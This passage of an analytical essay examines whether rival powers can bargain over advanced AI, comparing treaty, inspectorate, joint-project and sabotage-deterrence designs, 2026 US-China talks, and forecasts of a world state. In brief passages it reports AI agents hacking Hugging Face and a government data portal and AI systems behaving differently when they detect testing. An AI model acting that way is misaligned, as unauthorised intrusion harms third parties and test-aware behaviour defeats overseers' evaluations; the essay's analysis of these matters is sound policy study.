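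*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests other reasons to doubt that a government would start a war over AI: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, destroying a rival's programme may be impossible, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Against this, it cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. But if bargaining fails, B can also respond to the same fear by racing faster and taking fewer precautions, which looks much more likely than war.

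### Making a promise expensive to break

Patell and Guest examine how a country about to gain overwhelming power could reassure the others. Spending money now to show good faith fails, because a country that secretly plans to dominate has even more reason to spend it to keep its rivals patient. Public promises put the country's reputation at stake, but its reputation is worth little once it no longer needs partners. Its leaders may also be replaced, or their aims may change once domination is within reach.

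Escrow looks better in theory, but it's hard to see how the money could be kept safe from a country with a decisive strategic advantage. Jon Hovi and colleagues, whose work Assadi describes, proposed that countries deposit large sums when they sign environmental treaties and get them back if they keep their word. In the example above, A gains 36 by taking all of the later payout instead of its agreed 54. Its deposit would therefore have to exceed 36, more than a third of the whole prize, and A must be unable to seize it back.

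Fearon mentions a more promising remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. In the nineteenth century, great powers that gained territory sometimes "compensated" the others. With AI, A might share chips or models so that its chance of winning never reaches 0.95. This would prevent the shift in power, so nobody would have to trust A not to exploit it, but it would also give more actors access to dangerous systems.

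### What AI might add to a negotiation

**Fewer errors of judgement.** Assadi suggests that better foresight might have prevented the First World War, since the German, Russian and Austrian leaders did not foresee a total war. AI advisers could help leaders foresee such consequences if they were reliable in crises unlike anything in their training data and if leaders listened to them. Current evidence doesn't show that they would be reliable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes frontier systems as vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries and warns that AI trained on human data can inherit human biases. It also cites the strategist Kenneth Payne's warning that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

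**Negotiating agents.** *The Choice Transition* imagines AI proxies that work out thousands of agreements and bring them to people for approval. Two agents could even learn both sides' secrets, settle on fair terms and then be deleted to keep the secrets private. This would require each agent to represent its side faithfully and resist the other's tricks, and both sides would need proof that no copy survives. The essay reports no test of the idea. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI can be the more persuasive party, but this skill might make a government less willing to let its people or its agents talk to a rival's AI. Saving time would also help small organisations more than Washington and Beijing, which can afford plenty of diplomats.

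An AI inspector might protect a laboratory's secrets by examining everything there and reporting only whether the laboratory had kept to the agreement. Both governments would need to know that the inspector leaks nothing, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it has examined every relevant system. Patell and Guest call the technology for checking even known AI systems "relatively nascent", and say that ruling out secret systems might require invasive tracking of computing power. Another obstacle is that current AI systems can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

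The 2015 Underhanded C Contest shows how hard it is to trust a shared tool for verifying nuclear arms control. The contest asks programmers to write code that looks innocent to expert readers but does something malicious. That year's task was to write software that confirms an object is a real nuclear warhead without revealing its design. The winning entry could pass an object containing very little fissile material, which would let a country claim credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. Assadi credits Lennart Heim with the point that a programming language suited to formal proof might have blocked this trick, though the parties could still misread what they had written together.

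**Zero-knowledge proofs** are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi suggests that they could conceivably become a way for states to disclose only the facts that matter for a bargain. The United States might, for example, prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without helping anyone find them. The mathematics is well established, but the proofs apply only to data, and somebody still has to show that the data accurately describe those forces. Similarly, a proof about one AI model gives no information about another model in a hidden data centre.

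**Jointly empowered enforcers.** Rivals might together build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement whatever their makers later want. This would directly address the commitment problem, but it is the most technically demanding option. The machines would have to follow the treaty under pressure, contain no back door and be powerful enough to overrule the stronger party. Patell and Guest say that reliably making AI refuse certain requests is an unsolved problem, and anyone with a model's underlying files can cheaply undo some of the usual training. A system that follows the treaty might also help to build a successor that doesn't. AI systems have also broken rules meant to constrain them in several cases, including in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

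Some futurists expect AGIs to reach deals easily, because they could read each other's code and rewrite themselves to keep a promise. Assadi doubts this. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their code little better than we understand our brains, and technology may end up favouring deception over openness. Binding promises could also do harm, since a country able to commit itself to peace could commit itself to carrying out a threat. An enforcer that could overrule every state would be close to a singleton, so rivals who feared a singleton might refuse to build such an enforcer.

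### Will people come to want the same things?

A deal is easier if the parties disagree less about what they want. Greater wealth might help, because each extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has many. Ben Garfinkel, whom Assadi quotes, notes that prosperity also makes a neighbour more worth robbing, but concludes from the evidence that people become satisfied quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal overall. His conclusion depends on a feature of human psychology that future decision-makers might not share. It also applies better to consumption than to power, because two countries can both become rich but can't both be the stronger one.

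Moral and political views might converge too. A socialist and a conservative may disagree mainly about which policies work, in which case better social science would bring them closer. If there are objective moral truths, people might discover them as they discovered the laws of physics. Even if there are none, people who reflected carefully enough on their own values might reach similar conclusions. Assadi treats each possibility as uncertain, and notes that different people could reflect equally well and still reach different conclusions. Recognising moral truths would also not guarantee that governments acted on them, a point that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes about superintelligent machines.

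Moral convergence would also have to come before a race to AGI ended, and that race may be over in a few years. Philosophers have disagreed about the foundations of ethics for well over two thousand years. Even if governments shared an ideal of a just world, each could still insist on being the one to bring it about.

### Will a shock force agreement?

The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second, so perhaps an AI disaster would lead rival powers to an agreement that they would not reach through argument alone. The bargaining model gives this idea some support, because a shock makes leaders raise their estimates of the damage a conflict would do. If the damage to each side rises from 10 to 20, the overconfident A, who puts its chance of winning at 0.85, will settle for 65, and B will concede as much as 80, so a deal is possible again.

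The shock does less to solve the commitment problem. With costs of 20, a B that faces a sudden loss of power expects 20 from fighting now and still at most 10 from waiting. B prefers to wait only if the cost of fighting exceeds 30. A terrible enough disaster might raise the cost that far, but the historical record suggests that fear alone does not make promises binding. The United States never joined the League, which failed to prevent a second world war. The United Nations Charter gave five powers a veto, and states kept their armies. These are only two cases, however, and both organisations took shape under the leadership of states that had just won a war, which had partly settled who was strongest.

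An AI shock might not push rival powers toward a deal. A contained accident could frighten governments into cooperating, or each could blame the other's carelessness and decide that it had better win the AI race. Losing control of a superintelligence would be an unmistakable warning, but it might leave nobody able to act on it.

### Why AGI may be the harder bargain

Governments have managed some fisheries and have made some progress on climate change, and *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that this should not give much comfort. Its reasons map closely onto the bargaining model:

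- **The prize for cheating is huge.** A country that breaks a fishing quota gains some fish. One that secretly builds superintelligence may believe it will gain permanent security and most of the world's wealth, so ordinary penalties look trivial. The belief does not have to be correct to spoil a deal.
- **There may be few rounds.** There may be no next season in which to punish a cheat. Fearon compares states that fear elimination to two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by surprise, though each would rather live in peace than risk death in an open gunfight. A strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats is useless to someone who is already dead.
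- **The harm shows late.** Rivals may not agree on how dangerous an AI system is until after they needed to act.
- **Power can shift quickly.** Neither fish nor carbon emissions are likely to make one country able to dictate terms to all the others within a year or two.

In one respect, a deal on AI is easier to reach than one on climate change, because two countries lead its development and two parties can bargain more easily than nearly two hundred. Their lead may also be less secure than it appears, since others could catch up through theft or freely released models, which would make winning the race less valuable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, a deal made now may be better than one made after American racing has led China to join in.

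### What is inevitable about a deal

In Fearon's model, as long as both rivals would lose something by fighting and his other assumptions hold, there is a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. Rational rivals may still fail to reach it, and the model is mainly used to explain why they often do. They would need to agree closely enough about their relative strength, and to keep their promises after that strength had changed. If technology someday secured both conditions, a deal between rational powers would be very likely, but the model doesn't show that this will happen before one of them builds AGI.

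*The Choice Transition* guesses that some agent or group of agents is "very likely" to steer history deliberately at some point. A single conqueror could fulfil that forecast, so it could be correct even if rivals never reach a deal.

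## Forms of AI coordination short of a world government, and what states have done

If rival governments wanted a deal on advanced AI, they would still have to settle who runs it, how to check on one another and how to respond to violations. They could sign a treaty that caps or halts the training of the most capable systems. They could set up an agency to inspect data centres as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. Several countries could build AGI together and stop anyone else from building it. Without any agreement, governments could also threaten to sabotage projects they fear.

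| | Who decides | Who checks what | What happens to a violator | Sovereignty given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on training | The United States and China, each with a veto | Inspectors and spies check chips, training runs and researchers | Sanctions, then disruption of its AI work | A great deal for most states, less for the two with vetoes |
| Inspectorate | A board of member states | Inspectors check declared sites and some suspected ones | The board reports it, and other states decide what to do | Mostly privacy |
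| Joint project | Members, with votes in proportion to their stakes | Members watch each other inside the project and look for rival projects outside | Members have to stop it themselves | The right to build frontier AI alone |
| Threatened sabotage | Each capable state, for itself | Spies check whatever they can reach | Cyberattack, and in the end perhaps physical attack | None on paper |

None of these designs would give an international body a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. All of them would struggle most with a violation by the United States or China, because no international agency could forcibly stop either country.

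### A treaty on training

Governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group best known for arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, have written out a full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the amount of computation that goes into training a model. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. The draft has four rules:

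- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts, and it may use only methods from an approved list.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train an existing model further.

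The top limit is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier in 2025, so new models would have to be smaller than some that people already use. Governments have accepted such caps before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

An Executive Council would run the treaty, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It could act only if both agreed, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical agency that would do the daily work. In an emergency the agency's director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

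**Tracking chips would make the treaty checkable.** Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared sites. It would also have to give the agency a register of the chips' types, locations and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction.

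Intelligence services and police would look for undeclared chips by tracing sales, watching for unexplained electricity use and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, because old ones might be sufficient for a dangerous training run. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to declared sites, so they could tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of this monitoring, but they are still at an early stage.

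According to the draft, a cluster of 16 H100s takes about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At that rate, a cheat would need about 12,000 of these chips, worth nearly $400 million at 2025 prices, to finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the cap, within three months. That many chips would be hard to conceal from a determined intelligence service. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, about 150 chips could then train an equally capable model in the same time.

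Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research. This is the most intrusive part of their plan and probably the weakest. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers, and only hundreds may be essential, so a government could track a good share of them. But a state can hide ten researchers far more easily than 12,000 chips, and a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

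The treaty mainly controls training, on the assumption that nobody has yet trained a model that is dangerous simply to run. If somebody had already trained a system that could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would take much more surveillance.

A violator would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. States that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. Members would enforce all of these measures with their own forces, because the agency would have none.

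An inspection of a suspected secret site would need the consent of the whole council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on its own territory. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on each power's own spies, and would have the agency share everything it learns with both. If one caught the other cheating, it could threaten, impose sanctions, sabotage the project or go to war, much as it could without a treaty. The treaty could not compel either power to do anything, so it would not be a world government over them.

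Brazil or Indonesia might see this differently, because they would have no veto unless the council admitted them, and two foreign governments would set and enforce the rules on their data centres and researchers. On this one issue, Washington and Beijing would come close to ruling the world jointly. The draft defends this on the grounds that a race would concentrate power even more, since between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence.

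Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with openness and confidence-building. They see little use in a smaller coalition of cautious countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that under a joint pause without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

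### An inspectorate

An agency modelled on the IAEA would have a narrower job. Governments would declare their large AI data centres, and inspectors would visit to check the declarations. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities this way. Under a protocol its board approved in 1997, it can also look for undeclared nuclear material, and its inspectors may interview operators on those visits. It depends heavily on tips from governments. Satellite images and documents from member states helped it investigate undeclared enrichment in Iran, and intelligence led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea.

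The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish violators. Its board of 35 countries can report them to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Without Council action, enforcement is left to individual states. In June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States later joined in.

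Nuclear inspections have been reasonably successful by the standards of arms control. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it, but many experts think more countries would have built them without the treaty. The same level of success might not be enough for AI, since Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the rules as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

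An AI inspectorate would also have to be strictest where the IAEA is most lenient. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and the inspectors' main task is to stop others from getting them. The leading AI developers are in two of those five countries, the United States and China. An agency strong enough to enforce its findings against them would be hard to confine to AI, just as an armed IAEA would be hard to confine to uranium. An agency that only reports its findings would avoid this problem. If the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, reliable reports might be all that the two powers need.

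### A joint project

In the third design, governments build AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or at least in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into a dictatorship.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, not for war or science. A group of governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites. It shows that countries can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic importance.

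Under Forethought's proposal, a small group of democracies would found the AGI project and ban frontier training anywhere else. Their votes would depend on their financial stakes, and the United States would have 52%, enough to win any simple majority vote alone. To restrain it, the other members would need rules requiring larger majorities, or some physical control over the project. Forethought wants members to share control over the computers and the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. If no country could run the model without the others' keys, the United States could not simply take it, though it could seize any data centre on American soil.

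Intelsat is a poor precedent for a monopoly on AGI. A telephone network becomes more useful as more countries join, but much of AGI's strategic value lies in having it when others do not. Intelsat also failed to prevent a major rival. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, and the two coexisted for decades. An AGI project whose safety depended on a monopoly would not be safe with such a rival.

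A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* also objected that a multilateral project could hardly prevent the technology from spreading. Each additional government is another place from which someone might steal the weights. Tight security would help, but it conflicts with the openness members need to check what the project is doing.

The founders would also need a plan for China. They could admit it, which would mean sharing the world's most sensitive technology with a rival. They could persuade it to accept limits, which would require something like the chip inspections in MIRI's treaty. Or they could try to force it to accept them. If force worked, the project would have both AGI and the proven ability to stop every competitor, and it might well grow into a government.

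### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known account of coordination without a signed agreement. It describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for example by cyberattack, so the threat of sabotage could deter a government from starting any project that would give it overwhelming power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They think this mutual deterrence may soon exist between the major powers anyway, and want to make it stable.

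Each government would rely on its spies and decide for itself which projects were intolerable. None would give up any legal right, but each would have to accept that its rivals could use force to stop its most ambitious projects. Because great powers would enforce restraint on each other, the arrangement would be very far from world government, unless one state learned to sabotage everyone else's projects while protecting its own. That state would then decide who could build advanced AI.

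*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close. It argues that threats would probably only slow AI down, not halt it permanently. It also warns of military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which is extremely dangerous to threaten against a nuclear power.

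An AI accident could also be mistaken for an attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar incident was not deliberate. The mistake would be especially easy to make if both sides already expected sabotage.

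### Can agreements work without a higher authority?

People who think coordination needs no world government can point to the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under the INF Treaty of 1987 and START I of 1991, the two countries themselves were responsible for carrying out the terms and checking on each other. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in START I's first few years, and each side agreed to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They see no need for their proposed agency to have its own intelligence service, because every state that understood the danger would already have a strong reason to watch the others.

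Nuclear arms control treaties could tolerate some cheating. START I let each side deploy up to 6,000 warheads, so a few hidden ones would have made little difference, but a single hidden AI project might give its developer a decisive advantage. The treaties also could not stop a party from leaving. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

An agreement without a higher authority lasts only as long as each great power prefers it to the alternatives. An authority that could enforce the agreement would have to be stronger than the powers themselves, and would probably amount to a world government. The value of an agreement without one therefore depends on how long it has to last. Two governments might well keep an agreement for five years out of fear. MIRI's researchers think a halt might need to last for decades, through many changes of leader. Self-interest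 alone is much less likely to sustain an agreement for that long.

### What governments have discussed

By December 2026 no international agreement capped the training of AI systems or gave inspectors access to data centres, but governments were talking about AI more often and at a higher level.

The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), every government had an equal seat, and the organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The split is understandable, since most governments have no frontier developers to restrain and fear being left behind. In a UN News interview that appears in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI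 Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, Estonian co-chair Rein Tammsaar said frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries". The other governments can therefore take part in the dialogue on equal terms but have little control over frontier development.

A UN scientific panel co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa published a preliminary report five days before the dialogue. It found more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines around the world. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel considers these fragmented and rarely tested for effectiveness. The panel also pointed out that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel can advise but not regulate.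 A fuller report is expected in 2027, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

China has proposed a new international organisation for AI and presents itself as the champion of cooperation. In July, Xi Jinping said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This kind of cooperation would give poorer countries more access to AI but would not restrain the leading developers. It could even make restraint harder, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

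The exchanges between Washington and Beijing matter more for the designs above. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes it as part of their regular trade consultations. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Their official texts, quoted together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the term Donald Trump prefers. Before the leaders' next meeting, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel.

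US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These subjects are useful, and the two governments can discuss them without either slowing its AI development.

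Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. That day Trump told the summit's leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". A day later he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The two statements may be consistent. Trump objects to rules that others could impose on the United States, and a bargain with Xi would need his consent. That objection would rule out a UN regulator but not a two-power council in which each had a veto.

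The most specific result was about weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement was in no written statement. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned only preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control, and named no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation at the start. Eight days later, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep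 humans in charge of military AI*. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower version of the promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). The talks are part of the trade consultations, so they may suffer if trade relations worsen. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the leaders plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

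### What companies have promised

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Dario Amodei published a similarly titled essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in September. He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Outside evaluators could tell the public and rival companies more about what happens inside a laboratory, which any later agreement on pace would need, but their presence does not commit a company to any particular speed.

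Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September about the risks of AI, as the Associated Press reported. The council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. At about the same time Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, so signatories that ignore the accord have little reason to expect his administration to penalize them.

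Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November essay that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress also quoted by VOA, shared the essay and called for a ban on superintelligence.

### Binding limits, and how likely more are

The United States does enforce binding limits on AI hardware, but it directs them at China. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Both these controls and a treaty like MIRI's rely on the world's dependence on a few chipmakers, but the treaty would restrain every country, while the controls are meant to preserve an American lead, which Bessent called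 the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

On this record, more talks and a working incident channel look fairly likely, but a binding cap on training within the next few years does not. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was willing to talk partly because Trump felt sure the United States was ahead. If so, evidence that China was catching up could end the talks just when a race was becoming more dangerous.

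Nuclear history gives some reason not to dismiss these small steps. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they had come close to nuclear war the previous October, and they did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

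## Arguments that a world state is inevitable

Some scholars expect all of humanity to end up under one authority, whatever today's governments want. They think this distant outcome is easier to foresee than whether hotlines and summits will fail within a few years. Most of them extrapolate from a historical trend toward fewer and larger political units. The political scientist Alexander Wendt instead offers a theory of why such units would join together.

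### The trend toward larger units

For most of their history, people lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers. Chiefdoms, city-states and nation states came later, followed more recently by regional alliances and international bodies. Bostrom extends this trend to a singleton, which is one of his reasons for thinking the singleton hypothesis "more likely true than not". He cites Robert Wright's *Nonzero* (1999) for the history. Wright argues that new technologies keep creating situations in which people can gain by cooperating, and that larger and more complex societies develop to capture those gains.

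Bostrom also argues that better surveillance, lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to create, while wide use of cryptography could hinder one that depends on strong central control. He adds that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction might persuade people that they need a singleton, but people who thought its drawbacks and risks too great might resist it successfully. He gives no date for his forecast and doesn't claim that the outcome is inevitable.

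The anthropologist Carneiro goes further in his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State* and calls the trend "irresistible". He estimates that about half a million independent political units existed around 1500 BC, more than at any other time. Most were single villages. Villages kept growing and splitting, but larger units absorbed them faster than new ones appeared, and by 2005 only 193 units were left.

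Carneiro explains the trend by war in places that the losers cannot leave. The Kuikuru of central Brazil had more productive farms than the Inca, but they lived in an independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca empire had about ten million. Both regions had wars. In the Amazon, a defeated village could move to another part of the forest. The farming valleys of coastal Peru lie between desert, mountains and sea, so when the land ran out, the losers had to stay and obey the winners. Chiefdoms formed this way, then conquered each other and grew into states. Carneiro finds the same pattern along the Nile, in the Valley of Mexico and on Crete.

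This cause still partly applies, since a defeated country has no empty land to move to. But it also suggests how the trend could stall. Carneiro says that societies "never voluntarily give up their sovereignty", and nuclear weapons have made it far harder for one great power to conquer another. If he is right, the main cause of past growth no longer works between great powers. The American states are a partial exception, because they gave up much of their sovereignty by agreement in the 1780s, though they shared a language and had just fought a war together.

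### When the curve reaches one

In an interview published with the lecture, Carneiro says that a world government, if it comes, will take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands". His two counts are compatible with almost any date. A straight line through them reaches a single unit in 2006, while a constant percentage fall, which halves the number of units about every 310 years, reaches it around AD 4350.

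The starting figures are also very uncertain. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, cites Carneiro's earlier estimate of 600,000 political units in 1000 BC. A constant percentage decline from that figure to about 200 today would, if it continued, reach one around AD 3990. *More People and Yet Fewer States*, the opening chapter of a 2024 book by Rein Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok, gives only tens of thousands of tribes and states five thousand years ago. If there were 20,000 then, the same calculation gives a date of about AD 7800.

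A simple count also gives Monaco as much weight as India. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, a later chapter of the book, therefore uses an "effective number", a measure that political scientists usually apply to parties. This is one divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of the world's land or population. If one state had half the land and five others had a tenth each, the effective number would be 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3, although there were six states. The effective number has fallen exponentially over five thousand years. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) also extrapolates the growth of the largest state. Other forecasters have used quite different measures.

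| What the forecast extends | When one state would remain |
|---|---|
| Carneiro's counts, falling by a constant amount | 2006 |
| Carneiro's counts, falling by a constant percentage | About 4350 |
| Effective number of states, by area | About 3700 |
| Effective number of states, by population | About 5000 |
| Largest state's area | About 4400 |
| Largest state's share of world population | About 5300 |
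| Political integration in 289 archaeological traditions | By 5000 |
| Number of voters in the largest election | About 2150 |

*Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) bases the archaeological forecast on a quadratic curve fitted to 12,000 years of history. The last row comes from *One World Government by 2150*, a tongue-in-cheek forum post. The record for the most voters in one election has doubled about every 30 years for five centuries, and at that rate every living person, including babies, would vote in the same election by the middle of the next century. The joke is fair, because a curve can fit past data well and still have nothing to do with world government.

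Taagepera and Nemčok's own results show that such curves are imprecise predictors. They find that the effective number by population tends to be the square root of the effective number by area. If this rule held exactly, both numbers would reach one in the same year, since the square root of one is one, but the fitted curves put those dates 1,300 years apart. Taagepera and Nemčok also warn that "projections are not predictions" and that the number and size of states have often changed thoroughly within just a hundred years. So even if one of the slower curves is right, it would help little in forecasting the century in which AGI may arrive.

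### Why the trend might not continue

No state has ever governed all of humanity, so all of these curves extrapolate beyond what has been observed. Growth could stop with five states left, or two. A trend toward world leadership also need not end in world government. The Mongols tried to build a world empire and failed. *Long-Term Trends in World Politics* describes what followed as a different kind of order, in which Britain and then the United States led other states through navies, bases and alliances without ruling them.

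Decolonisation also reversed the trend for much of the twentieth century. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193. *Global State Formation* argues that the break-up of old empires has only "masked" the growth of political units, which is still visible in the succession of leading states from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, and in the rise of international organisations. This is only partly convincing. The United States is much larger than Britain, but it governs about 4% of the world's people, while the British Empire at its height governed more than a fifth. States do cooperate more through international organisations, but most of these organisations cannot compel a great power to do anything.

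Reversals like this are normal. According to *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, every system of neighbouring political units has gone through cycles in which one unit becomes large and powerful and then declines. Occasionally a unit grows larger than any before it in the same system, and these rare jumps produce the long upward trend. Someone who lived through half a cycle could easily mistake it for the trend. Even so, Turchin (2005) judged in a research proposal that the growth of states "will probably eventually result" in a single one. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* calls a world government only a "possible" future stage.

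Path dependence is another problem with extending the trend. In *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, published by E-International Relations, Dillon Tatum gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout slowed typists down so that early typewriters would not jam. People still use it because so many have learned it. Chance events can similarly set an institution on a course that is hard to leave, and later chance events can divert it. Tatum concludes that scholars can explain afterwards why an institution lasted, but cannot know in advance that it will last or that it is developing toward some final form.

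This is a good reason not to be certain of anything based on the trend alone. It is a weaker objection to Wendt, who thinks that every path leads to a world state. To answer him, a critic has to describe a path that ends somewhere else. One possibility, by analogy with the keyboard, is that nuclear-armed states might keep a dangerous arrangement indefinitely because changing it always looked more dangerous.

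### Weapons and the size of states

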